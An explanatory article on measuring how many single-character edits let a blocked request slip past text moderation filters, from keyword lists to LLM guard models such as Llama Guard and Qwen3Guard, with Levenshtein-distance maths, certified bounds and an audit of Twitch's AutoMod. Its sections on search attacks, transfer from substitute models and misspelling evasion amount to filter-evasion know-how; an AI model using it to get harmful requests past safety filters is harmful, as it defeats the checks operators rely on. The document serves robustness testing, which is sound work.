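# Character edit budgets and text moderation filters: measuring robustness with Levenshtein distance

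## Text filters, Levenshtein distance and the edit budget

A text moderation filter is a program that decides whether to let a piece of text through. Websites run such filters on comments and messages, and companies that offer language models run them on users' requests and the models' answers. Some people misspell words on purpose to get past a filter, and many more do so by accident, so anyone who relies on a filter needs to know how much misspelling it tolerates. One way to measure this is to find the smallest number of single-character changes that gets a blocked request past the filter while the recipient can still tell what the writer wants. The filter gives little protection against a request that needs only one change, and a good deal more against one that needs twelve.

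The usual measure for such changes is the Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character, and the Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. A robustness test normally fixes an edit budget, k, the largest number of edits the attacker may make. All the texts within distance k of a starting text make up its edit ball.

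### What filters take in and give back

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase on its list. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers one to customers who build applications on language models. The customer enters words or phrases, and the filter looks for exact matches, so the result is either a match or no match. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the filter checks both users' prompts and the model's responses, and customers can switch on a ready-made profanity list. Other keyword filters match approximately, so a listed word with a typo still counts as a match.

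A learned classifier works without a list. Engineers train a model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and the model then scores each new text. OpenAI's moderation model is typical. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text and images and returns one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The company's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories and describes the score as the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the input contains that kind of content. The guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and leaves the decision to block to them.

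Many services run both kinds of filter on the same text, so an attacker has to get past both. A sample response in Microsoft's documentation for its content safety service includes a match on the customer's own blocklist and severity levels from a learned model, with 4 for violence, 2 for hate, and 0 for sexual content and self-harm.

A guard model is a learned classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model, and it is often a language model itself. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built an early one at Meta from the smallest version of Llama 2 and trained it on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input contains the conversation, the safety guidelines in plain words, an instruction on whose messages to judge, and the format of the answer. The answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" answer has a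 second line that lists the violated categories. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model handles text, so the probability of that token can also serve as a score.

Newer guard models offer more than two labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In loose mode, edits only need to change a request's label from "unsafe" to "controversial" to get it past the filter. A separate streaming variant labels a response token by token as the language model generates it.

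Turning a score into a decision takes a threshold. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write out the usual calculation for guard models. The model produces one raw number for the word "unsafe", u, and another for "safe", s, and the probability of "unsafe" is

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

The filter blocks the text when p reaches the threshold t. With u = 2 and s = 0, for example, p is 0.88, so a filter with t = 0.5 blocks the text and one with t = 0.9 passes it, even though both use the same model. A lower threshold means stricter enforcement. Ding and colleagues suggest thresholds for their own model, which scores risk from 0 to 100: 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

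Lowering the filter's threshold can increase the number of edits an attacker needs or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it, because any text that passes at the lower threshold also passes at the higher one. Lowering the threshold also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks. A filter that blocks everything cannot be evaded by misspelling but is useless, so an edit count means little without the false positive rate.

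Operators don't always choose this setting carefully, and the customary threshold is 0.5. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on Southeast Asian languages. ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their best F1 scores, which balance missed harm against false alarms, at thresholds near 0.1. Some systems set a different threshold for each category. In one configuration of *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle both images and text, the thresholds for text queries range from 10% to 87%. A filter can also have more than two outcomes. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the classifier is too uncertain, and allows the rest. Measuring evasion of such a system requires first stating whether "review" counts as passing.

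### Computing the distance

Let a be a text of m characters and b a text of n characters. Write d(i, j) for the Levenshtein distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. These rules determine every value:

- d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because turning a text into the empty text means deleting all of it, and building a text from nothing means inserting all of it.
- If the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, then d(i, j) = d(i−1, j−1). The matching characters cost nothing.
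- Otherwise d(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of d(i−1, j), d(i, j−1) and d(i−1, j−1). In that order, the options stand for deleting the last character of a, inserting the last character of b, and substituting one for the other.

The Levenshtein distance is d(m, n). *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent recursion that works from the front of the text, and illustrates it with "Hello". The distance from "Hello" to "Helo", "Hallo" or "Helloo" is 1, and the distance to "Haloo" is 2.

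A program that followed the rules literally would solve the same small problems over and over, and its running time would grow exponentially. The standard method, which Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer set out in 1974 and several others found independently, computes each value once and stores it in a table. Here is the table for "kitten" and "sitting", with "kitten" down the side. Each cell gives the distance between the part of "kitten" down to that row and the part of "sitting" up to that column.

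| | (empty) | s | i | t | t | i | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| k | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| i | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t | 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| n | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** | **3** |

The first rule gives the top row and the left column. The program then fills the remaining cells row by row. In the cell for "k" and "s", the characters differ and the smallest neighbour is 0, so the value is 1. In the cell for "ki" and "si", the last characters match, so the program copies the 1 from the upper left. The bottom right cell gives the distance, 3. The bold cells show one way to make the change in three edits: substitute "s" for "k", keep "itt", substitute "i" for "e", keep "n", and insert "g".

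Each cell takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths, m × n. Two 600-character news items require about 360,000 cells, which a computer fills almost at once. Often a test only has to determine whether the distance exceeds k, and then most of the table is unnecessary. A cell more than k steps off the diagonal must hold a value above k, because the two beginnings it compares differ in length by more than k characters. With k = 5, the program only has to fill a band eleven cells wide, or about 6,600 cells.

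Levenshtein distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A search program that makes five single-character edits in sequence therefore ends at a distance of at most five from the original. The distance may be smaller, for instance if a later edit undid an earlier one, so testers should report the distance calculated directly between the original and final texts rather than the number of edits in the program's log.

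### Other ways of counting

Published results use several measures with similar names, and their values can't be converted into one another. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It allows only substitutions, so a single inserted character can shift the characters after it and make them all count as differences. "Flaw" and "lawn" differ in all four positions, but their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the "f" and adding an "n" at the end turns "flaw" into "lawn".

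Swapping two neighbouring letters, an ordinary typing slip, counts as two edits under Levenshtein distance but one under Damerau–Levenshtein distance. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses Levenshtein distance, so changing "Team" to "Taem" counts as two edits, while changing it to "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam" counts as one. A test with an edit budget of k = 1 therefore excludes swaps unless it uses Damerau–Levenshtein distance.

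*AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on robustness proofs, defines edit distance for any subset of deletion, insertion and substitution. If only deletions are allowed, the distance from "Hello" to "Helo" is 1, but deletions cannot turn "Helo" back into "Hello", so the measure is no longer symmetric.

The size of an edit depends on whether it is counted in words or characters. Replacing "parrot" with "macaw" is one word substitution but five character edits. Conversely, an attacker can alter many words with few character edits by spreading them out. In experiments where Gao and colleagues changed one character per word, a budget of 30 edits meant 30 altered words. For the spam emails in their collection, which average 773 characters or 190 words, that is 4% of the characters but 16% of the words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Levenshtein formula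 to tokens, which are often pieces of words, so the result also depends on the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens.

The Levenshtein distance between two texts depends on whether the program compares bytes, code points or the characters a reader sees. The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a code point, to each letter, accent and symbol. The storage format UTF-8 encodes each code point as one to four bytes. One visible character may consist of several code points. For example, é can be either a single code point or a plain e followed by a separate accent.

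| Change | Bytes (UTF-8) | Code points | Visible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cafe" to "café", with é as one code point | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "café" with é as one code point to "café" with e plus a separate accent | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deleting one family emoji made of three joined figures | 18 | 5 | 1 |

The zero in the table assumes that the program first normalises the text, converting equivalent encodings of a character to one form. Without that step, even a comparison of visible characters would count a difference nobody can see. For English text in plain letters, all the columns agree, so the issue is easy to miss. In Polish, each accented letter takes two bytes in UTF-8, so replacing one with its plain counterpart is one edit in code points and two in bytes. Python's built-in strings are sequences of code points. A test report has to include the unit and whether the program normalised the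 text.

### The minimum evasion distance

With a distance in hand, the quantity at the centre of the subject can have an exact definition. Let x be a request that the filter F blocks. Let C(x, y) be true when the edited text y still conveys the request x to its recipient, who may be a person or a language model. The minimum evasion distance of x is

D(x) = the smallest Levenshtein distance from x to any text y such that F passes y and C(x, y) is true.

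If no such text exists, D(x) is infinite. A text that meets both conditions is a valid evasion.

The condition on meaning is needed because passing the filter is easy without it. Deleting the whole request gives an empty text, which any sensible filter passes. A single edit can also change the meaning. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a filter blocks requests about parrots. One edit turns "Where can I buy a parrot" into "Where can I buy a carrot", which the filter correctly passes because the question is now about vegetables. "Where can I buy a parot" is also one edit away, but any reader still understands it as the original request. If the filter passes that text, it has failed, and D(x) = 1.

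A large number of edits can also leave a text's meaning almost unchanged. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, includes altered copies of its test texts. The copies differ from the originals by an average of 54.2 edits, about 8.1% of the length, largely because one kind of alteration replaced every accented letter with a plain one. An automatic comparison of meaning still gave an average similarity of 97.6%. Because 54 edits can leave a request intact and one edit can destroy it, no value of k can replace C, and a person or program still has to judge whether the request survives.

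D(x) depends on the filter and its threshold, so it may change if the operator moves the threshold or the vendor retrains the model. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns in its developer guide that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. A measured evasion distance therefore needs a date and a model version.

### Bounds from above and below

For a learned classifier, nobody can find D(x) by trying every text, because the number of texts within k edits of x grows too quickly with k. Researchers instead find upper and lower bounds on D(x).

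A successful search gives an upper bound on D(x). If it finds a valid evasion at distance 4, then D(x) is at most 4, but a better search might find one at distance 3. Such bounds can be loose. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran many search methods against the same classifier, which sorted news items by topic. Their own method changed the predicted topic for 98.51% of the texts, at an average distance of 3.68. The older method of Gao and colleagues succeeded on 60.51%, at an average of 11.75, and TextFooler, which replaces whole words, succeeded on 78.98%, at an average of 53.18. The comparison is rough because each average covers only the texts on which that method succeeded. Still, a tester who had only the oldest of these tools would have thought the classifier much more robust than it is.

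A failed search establishes nothing about D(x), because an evasion may exist where the program didn't look. Only a proof that covers every text in the edit ball at once gives a lower bound. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) give such a proof for convolutional classifiers, a type of neural network that slides small pattern detectors along the text. They compute an upper bound G on how much one edit can change the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. A text with margin g therefore keeps its label under any sequence of up to g/G edits, rounded down, and this number is called its certified radius. If g = 2.6 and G = 1, the certified radius is 2, so an evasion needs at least 3 edits.

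Put together, a certified radius of r and a valid evasion at distance u give

r + 1 ≤ D(x) ≤ u.

The value is exact when u equals r + 1, but there is usually a gap between the two. On the news task, 38.80% of the texts provably keep their correct label under any one edit, and 13.93% under any two, according to the certification method. Those figures are for convolutional classifiers trained for the purpose, while the average of 3.68 edits is for a different model, BERT. They can't be combined into an interval because both bounds have to come from the same filter.

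Proofs and searches also treat meaning differently. A proof of this kind guarantees that no text within r edits changes the label. That rules out valid evasions within r edits too, so the lower bound on D(x) holds without any judgement about meaning. The bound may be lower than necessary, though. In the parrot example, a filter that caught every misspelling of "parrot" but rightly passed "carrot" would have a certified radius of 0, since one edit does change the decision. A search result has to be checked for meaning, because a text that passes the filter but no longer conveys the request gives no upper bound on D(x). A tester who counts it will report the filter as weaker than it is.

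### One filter, many distances

D(x) is defined for a single request, and it varies across the requests a filter handles. Some requests score just above the threshold, where one typo is enough to change the decision, and others score so high that small changes make no difference. In the news experiment, the distances averaged 3.68 edits with a standard deviation of 3.08. Every successful change takes at least one edit, so with a spread that wide the distances cannot lie evenly around the average. Many texts needed only one or two edits, and a minority needed far more. Searches that count whole words produce a similar distribution. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks changed a single word, and a long tail needed several.

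Two filters with the same average D(x) can differ in robustness at a given edit budget k. Suppose every blocked request has D(x) = 3 on one filter, while on another half have D(x) = 1 and half have D(x) = 5, so both average 3. An attacker with a budget of one edit gets nothing past the first filter and half of all requests past the second. With a budget of four edits, the attacker gets everything past the first filter but still only half past the second. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on k. The average also becomes infinite if even one request has no valid evasion, because that request's distance is infinite.

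The natural summary is therefore a curve showing, for each k, the share of blocked requests with D(x) ≤ k. Published studies mostly report related figures. Robust accuracy at k is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly under every change of at most k edits. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which a search finds a change that flips the decision. As before, a search can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof can give only a lower bound.

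The curve also depends on which requests are in the test set. OpenAI's reported accuracy for its moderation model, where 1 is perfect, ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. If a model separates harmful from harmless text poorly in one category, more of that category's requests are probably close enough to the threshold for a few edits to move them across it. A test set with many such requests would make the same filter look less robust.

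### What the attacker can see

D(x) is defined by the closest valid evasion, whether or not an attacker can find it. What the attacker sees affects how close a search comes to that evasion, and so how tight the upper bound on D(x) is.

Gao and colleagues make the usual distinction between black-box and white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the model, its parameters and the features it computes from the input. For filters, the black-box case needs to be divided further by what the filter returns. If it returns scores, the attacker learns after each edit whether the text has moved closer to the threshold, even while it remains blocked. If it returns only decisions, nearly all failed attempts look the same, and the search is much slower. Microsoft's severity levels are an intermediate case, since a small change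 in the underlying score may not change the level.

Access to the model itself removes most limits on the attacker, who can compute gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the model's internal representation of the text. The attacker can also run as many trials as the hardware allows without the operator noticing. This setting is realistic for any service built on published weights, such as those of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

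More access to a model doesn't guarantee a better search. Gao and colleagues compared their black-box method with one that used gradients to choose which words to alter. With up to 30 edits on a word-based classifier, the gradient method cut accuracy by 16% on average across eight datasets, while the best black-box variant cut it by 68%. Gradients describe the effects of small, continuous changes to a model's input, but replacing a letter makes a large, discrete change. The comparison involves one simple gradient method from 2018, so it shows only that a white-box test can still use a weak search.

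Withholding the scores is not enough to protect a filter either. In the same study, texts that the researchers altered to mislead one classifier also misled others trained for the same task, whose accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. An attacker who sees only decisions can therefore prepare the edits on a substitute model and try the results on the real one. The cautious way for operators to test their own filter is to search with full access to the model and its scores, and to keep the smallest valid distance that any method finds.

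## How many edits a keyword filter tolerates

A keyword filter follows an explicit rule, so anyone who has its word list can calculate how many edits a text needs to get past it. Suppose a community site blocks "raffle" and "bingo" to keep out advertisements for unlicensed gambling. The filter ignores case and looks for these words anywhere in the text. "Our raffle is on Friday" contains one match, and changing any letter of "raffle" removes the match. If readers still recognise the word, the minimum evasion distance is 1.

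"Raffle on Friday, bingo on Sunday, raffle again on Monday" contains three matches for the keywords "raffle" and "bingo". They share no characters, and an edit changes the text at only one place, so the attacker needs three edits. In general, the attacker needs at least m edits, where m is the largest number of matches in the text that don't overlap one another. One edit can break several overlapping matches. If the list also contains "raffle ticket", that phrase produces two matches, but one edit to "raffle" breaks both.

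An edit can also create a match. If a list contains "cart" and "cat", deleting the "r" from "cart" removes one match and creates another. Substituting a character that occurs in no list entry avoids this problem, and m such substitutions are always enough to clear the text. The same problem arises in privacy research. In *String Sanitization Under Edit Distance*, Mieno, Pissis and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change that removes all sensitive patterns from a record, such as a shopping history, while keeping the harmless patterns in order. In one example, joining the harmless pieces "abb", "bbb" and "bba" would produce the forbidden "abbba", so the solution keeps a "#" between two of them.

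For more complicated lists, a computer can calculate the distance. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) gives an exact algorithm for the distance from a text to any set of texts that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The texts that a keyword filter passes form such a set. The algorithm combines an automaton that assigns every possible text its distance from the original with one that accepts only the texts the filter passes. The path with the fewest edits through the combined automaton gives the distance. Because the algorithm ignores meaning, the result is guaranteed only to be a lower bound on D(x). It equals D(x) whenever one of the nearest passing texts still conveys the request, which is common when the change is one letter in a long word.

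### Edited spaces

The number of edits needed changes if the filter splits the text at spaces and compares each word with the list. "Raffle bingo night" contains two matches, but deleting the first space removes both, because "rafflebingo" is not on the list. Since an edit can affect at most two words, the distance for a text with m matches is between m/2, rounded up, and m. For example, four listed words in a row need only two edits.

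A filter that searches the running text still finds both words inside "rafflebingo", so the attacker needs two edits. But it also finds listed words inside harmless ones. If the gambling list includes "bet", the filter blocks "better", "between" and "alphabet". In April 1996, the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

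### Adding a tolerance

A filter can catch misspellings by blocking any stretch of text within t edits of a list entry. The number t is the filter's tolerance, and t = 0 is exact matching. If "raffle" is on the list, a filter with t = 1 also blocks "rafle" and "rafffle".

Suppose an attacker starts with a correctly spelled "raffle" and makes at most t edits to it. The result is within t edits of the list entry by definition, so the filter still blocks it. Breaking the match therefore takes at least t + 1 edits. Now take a text with m matches that don't overlap. If the attacker makes fewer than m(t + 1) edits in total, at least one match has received t edits or fewer, and that match alone is enough to block the text. The attacker therefore needs at least

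m(t + 1) edits.

Breaking three matches takes three edits at t = 0, six at t = 1 and nine at t = 2. The true number may be higher, because a changed word can land within t edits of another entry, or infinite, if no number of edits gets the text past the filter. At t = 2, getting "bet" past the filter takes three edits, enough to replace every letter, so the reader may no longer recognize the word. A word already misspelled in the original text may need fewer edits. If it starts s edits from the list entry, the triangle inequality guarantees only that breaking the match takes at least t + 1 − s more.

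The formula holds for filters that search running text, but edits to spaces can bypass the tolerance of filters that match word by word. Inserting one space turns "raffle" into "raf fle", and each half is three edits from the original word, so even a filter with t = 2 passes both. Deleting the space in "raffle bingo" gives "rafflebingo", which is five edits from "raffle" and six from "bingo". Raising a word-by-word filter's tolerance from 0 to 2 therefore leaves the number of edits an attacker needs at one, although the operator may expect it to triple.

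### Matching approximately at speed

Approximate matching takes much more computation than looking up a word in a list, though well-designed methods make it fast. To compare one word with one entry, a program only has to fill a narrow band of the distance table, which is three cells wide when the filter tolerates one edit (t = 1).

*Fast Approximate Search in Large Dictionaries* (Mihov and Schulz, 2004) describes a small change to the table that allows it to search running text. The list entry goes down the side, the text goes along the top, and the program fills the top row with zeros so that a match can begin anywhere in the text without adding to the distance. Each number in the bottom row is then the smallest distance between the entry and any stretch of text ending at that point. For "raffle" and the text "giraffe", the bottom row is 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The final 1 means that a stretch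 ending at the last letter, "raffe", is one edit from "raffle", so a filter with t = 1 blocks the word "giraffe".

Filling a table for every entry is slow if the list is long, and a Levenshtein automaton avoids this. Schulz and Mihov (2002) showed in *Fast string correction with Levenshtein automata* how to build an automaton that accepts exactly the words within a fixed edit tolerance of any given word. For a fixed tolerance, construction time grows in proportion to the length of the word. Each state records how far into the word the automaton may have reached and how many edits it has counted so far.

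With t = 1, the automaton for "raffle" accepts "rafle". After "raf", it has matched three letters with no edits. The next letter is "l", whereas "raffle" has a second "f" there. Someone may have inserted the "l", substituted it for the second "f", or deleted the second "f". The automaton keeps all three possibilities, each with one edit counted. The last letter, "e", fits only the deletion, which brings the automaton to the end of "raffle" with one edit, the most that t allows.

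The program can also store the whole list as an automaton, in which entries with the same beginning share a path, and step through it and the Levenshtein automaton together. When the Levenshtein automaton can no longer reach a match, the program skips every entry with that beginning. In their 2004 paper, Mihov and Schulz tested an improved version of this method on a Bulgarian dictionary of nearly a million words. Finding all words within one edit of a ten-letter input took 0.088 milliseconds on average. They estimated that checking the dictionary word by word would take about a second.

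Long entries allow another shortcut. If a text differs from an entry by at most t edits and the entry is cut into t + 1 pieces, at least one piece must appear in the text unchanged. For "raffle" and t = 1, the pieces could be "raf" and "fle", and a text that contains neither cannot contain a match. The method in *Good parts first* (Gerdjikov, Mihov and colleagues, 2013) starts from such an exact piece and extends it to the left and right, allowing more errors as the match grows. A search that starts at the first letter has to allow all the errors from the start, so it follows many beginnings that never become matches. The method gave its largest gains on collections of book titles and full sentences, so it would suit blocklists of phrases.

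Other methods rely on the triangle inequality. *Improved Fast Similarity Search in Dictionaries* (2010) describes grouping entries by their distance from a chosen reference word. If an incoming word is five edits from the reference word and t = 1, only entries four, five or six edits from the reference word can match, and the program skips the rest.

Raising the tolerance makes the filter block more harmless text. This deters operators more than computing time, which is seldom an obstacle with methods this fast.

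### The price in harmless words

Word-by-word matching of "raffle" with t = 1 also blocks "baffle", "waffle", "ruffle" and "riffle". It catches "raffles" and "raffled" too, which the operator probably wants. If the filter searches running text, it also blocks "snaffle" and "giraffe". At t = 2 it blocks "traffic" and "paraffin", because both contain "raff", which is two deletions from "raffle". It also blocks "the staff left", because "aff le" is two edits from "raffle".

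Short blocked words cause many more false positives. Substituting one letter of "cat" can produce 75 different strings, and *The Tool for Automatic Analysis of Decoding Ambiguity (TAADA)*, which describes software for measuring how hard words are to read, lists 18 of them as English words, including "can", "car" and "eat". Substituting one letter of "raffle" can produce 150 strings, but only the four above are at all familiar. The alphabet allows 17,576 strings of three letters and about 309 million of six, so real words make up a much larger share of the short strings. Many short words are also very common. A filter that blocks "cat" with t = 1 also blocks messages containing "can" or "at", which are a large share of all English messages. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on real harmless messages, because a count of neighbouring dictionary words gives "riffle"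 the same weight as "can".

Not every word has such neighbours. *CLEARPOND* (Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues, 2012) counted, for each of the 27,751 most frequent English words in film and television subtitles, how many of the others were one edit away. The average was 2.83, but 35.9% of the words had none. A filter that matches word by word could block any of those words with a tolerance of 1 and would block no other word in the collection.

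Mihov and Schulz's dictionary tests show roughly how fast the number of neighbouring words grows as more edits are allowed. They put up to four random errors into Bulgarian words and counted the dictionary words within one, two and three edits of each resulting string.

| Length of the input | Words within 1 edit | Within 2 edits | Within 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 12.0 | 285 | 2,983 |
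| 6 letters | 4.1 | 63 | 823 |
| 10 letters | 2.3 | 17 | 122 |
| 14 letters | 1.1 | 4.8 | 19 |

The exact figures come from matching garbled inputs against a very large Bulgarian dictionary, so they don't carry over to an English blocklist, but the pattern probably does. Each additional edit the filter tolerates forces the attacker to make one more edit to evade a match, while for short and medium-length words it multiplies the number of neighbours several times over. A three-letter input with a tolerance of 1 has about as many neighbours as a ten-letter input with a tolerance of 2.

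Search engines have the same problem with misspelled queries, and a common solution is to let the tolerance depend on the length of the word. Elasticsearch has an automatic setting that allows no edits for words of one or two letters, one edit for three to five letters, and two for longer words. Its guide explains that a limit of two edits would be too loose for short words because it can turn "hat" into "mad". The guide also cites an old finding by Frederick Damerau that 80% of misspellings are a single edit from the correct word. *Class Fuzziness*, the documentation for a related search engine called OpenSearch, describes a similar setting with cut-offs at three and six letters.

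If a filter used this rule, hiding a blocked word would take one more edit than the tolerance for its length. A text containing "raffle", "bingo" and "bet" once each would need at least 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 edits to pass the filter. Long words would be the best protected, while a single edit would hide a blocked word of two letters.

Settings designed for search don't always suit moderation, though. A wrong search result does little harm, but a wrongly blocked message never arrives, and with the automatic setting a block on "bet" still catches "be", "get" and "best". A filter built on Elasticsearch's fuzzy queries could also miss a misspelling within its tolerance because, according to Elastic, each query creates at most 50 variations of a word by default. The bound of t + 1 edits would then no longer hold. Damerau's figure describes accidental errors, whereas someone trying to evade a filter can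 make a second edit.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Operators rarely publish their lists, so outsiders have to infer from a filter's decisions how much it depends on particular words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod this way. AutoMod is the tool that holds back chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. Twitch says it uses machine learning, and streamers can add their own blocklists. The researchers created streams that nobody else could see. One automated account posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and the reasons listed. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text, mostly with the relevant filters at their strictest level.

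AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught 41% in a collection written to fool classifiers, but only 6% and 7% in two collections of hatred expressed by implication. Among posts from real websites that every annotator had called offensive, it caught 19%. The text contained enough information to do better. On a balanced sample of 10,000 messages, seven language models given only Twitch's guidelines as instructions caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24%.

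A language model judged that 89.8% of the missed messages contained no swear words. To test whether slurs made the difference, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had passed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions, a use that Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. On these tests, AutoMod behaved much like a keyword filter, whatever model it uses.

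An edit count measures only part of a keyword filter's weakness. A hateful message that contains no listed word passes without any edits, and most of the hateful messages in this audit were of this kind.

The audit also included a small test of altered spellings. GPT-4o wrote sentences using 50 sensitive expressions, each spelled normally and in six altered ways, ranging from a slight respelling to writing the letters backwards. AutoMod blocked every sentence with the normal spelling, but between 0% and 42% of those with altered spellings, depending on the kind of change.

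That is a steep fall, but it can't be converted into an evasion distance because the researchers grouped the results by kind of change, not by number of edits. With "raffle" as a stand-in, doubling a letter takes one edit and reversing the word takes four. Many readers wouldn't recognize the reversed word, "elffar", so the 0% for reversed spellings may include texts that are not valid evasions. Each rate is based on only 50 expressions, and the sentences around them differed between versions.

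AutoMod was stricter with certain frequent slurs, catching every altered form except the reversed one. Twitch may have set a higher tolerance for those words or listed their usual misspellings, and the test results fit either explanation. With a tolerance of t, an attacker needs at least t + 1 edits to evade the filter, whereas a list misses any misspelling that isn't on it, even one a single edit away from the slur.

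## How one changed character moves a learned classifier

An edit affects a keyword filter only if it breaks or creates a match. A learned classifier bases its score on the whole text, and its operator has no word list from which to work out how many edits it tolerates. Changing one letter changes how the tokeniser splits the word. The new pieces have different associations from the original token, so the score moves, and the decision reverses only if the score crosses the threshold.

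### From characters to tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from a large collection of text before they train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words usually become one token, while rare words and misspellings become several.

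*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) shows how various tokenisers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The typo swaps two letters, so it counts as two edits.

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" | Original tokens still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro | 0 of 1 |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro | 0 of 1 |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 0 of 1 |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro | 0 of 2 |
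| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 4 of 6 |

Although a reader sees nearly the same word, a model with one of the first four tokenisers gets none of the tokens it would have got from the correct spelling. ByT5 splits text into single bytes, so a typo affects only the bytes where it occurs.

### From tokens to associations

The model receives each token as a number, without its letters, and looks up the list of values, called a vector, that was learned for that number in training. The numbers for "doct" and "ro" have no built-in connection to "doctor". If the model treats them as related, it learned to do so from misspellings in its training data.

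Some pieces are too rare for the model to have learned much about them. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), a paper on cleaning up vocabularies, an extra "s" in "assembly" turns one familiar token into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that it may confuse some models. An edit can also raise a filter's score. Because "ass" is common and has associations of its own, a filter for insults might rate the misspelling as worse than the correct word.

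An edit can do harm without splitting a word into more tokens. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied how typos that leave the number of tokens unchanged alter a language model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. They measured the change as the angle between the states with and without the typo. At the altered token, the average angle was between 43° and 56° in three models, whereas the final states of two unrelated prompts differed by only about 35° in one of those models. The disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The words around a typo therefore help a model recover, but a classifier that relies on the state near the typo works from a distorted input.

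### One strong word or five weaker ones

Suppose the community site from the previous section replaces its keyword filter with a learned classifier for gambling advertisements. The classifier starts from a bias of −1.0, adds each word's contribution, and blocks the text if the total is above 0. Most words contribute nothing.

In "Our raffle is on Friday", the word "raffle" contributes +3.1, which brings the score to 2.1, and the classifier blocks the text. Deleting one "f" breaks the word into pieces that together contribute only +0.4. The score falls to −0.6, so the text passes.

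A second advertisement reads "Tickets for the draw are here, and the winner gets a prize from the jackpot". The words "tickets", "draw", "winner", "prize" and "jackpot" contribute +0.62 each, which again adds up to 3.1. Editing one of these words reduces its contribution to +0.08, a loss of 0.54.

| Words edited | Score with one strong word | Score with five weaker words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
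| 1 | −0.60 | 1.56 |
| 2 | | 1.02 |
| 3 | | 0.48 |
| 4 | | −0.06 |

The second text needs four edits. If these are the only edits available and readers still understand the result, the minimum evasion distances are 1 and 4, although both texts started with the same score of 2.1. Under the formula for guard models given earlier, that score corresponds to a probability of 89%.

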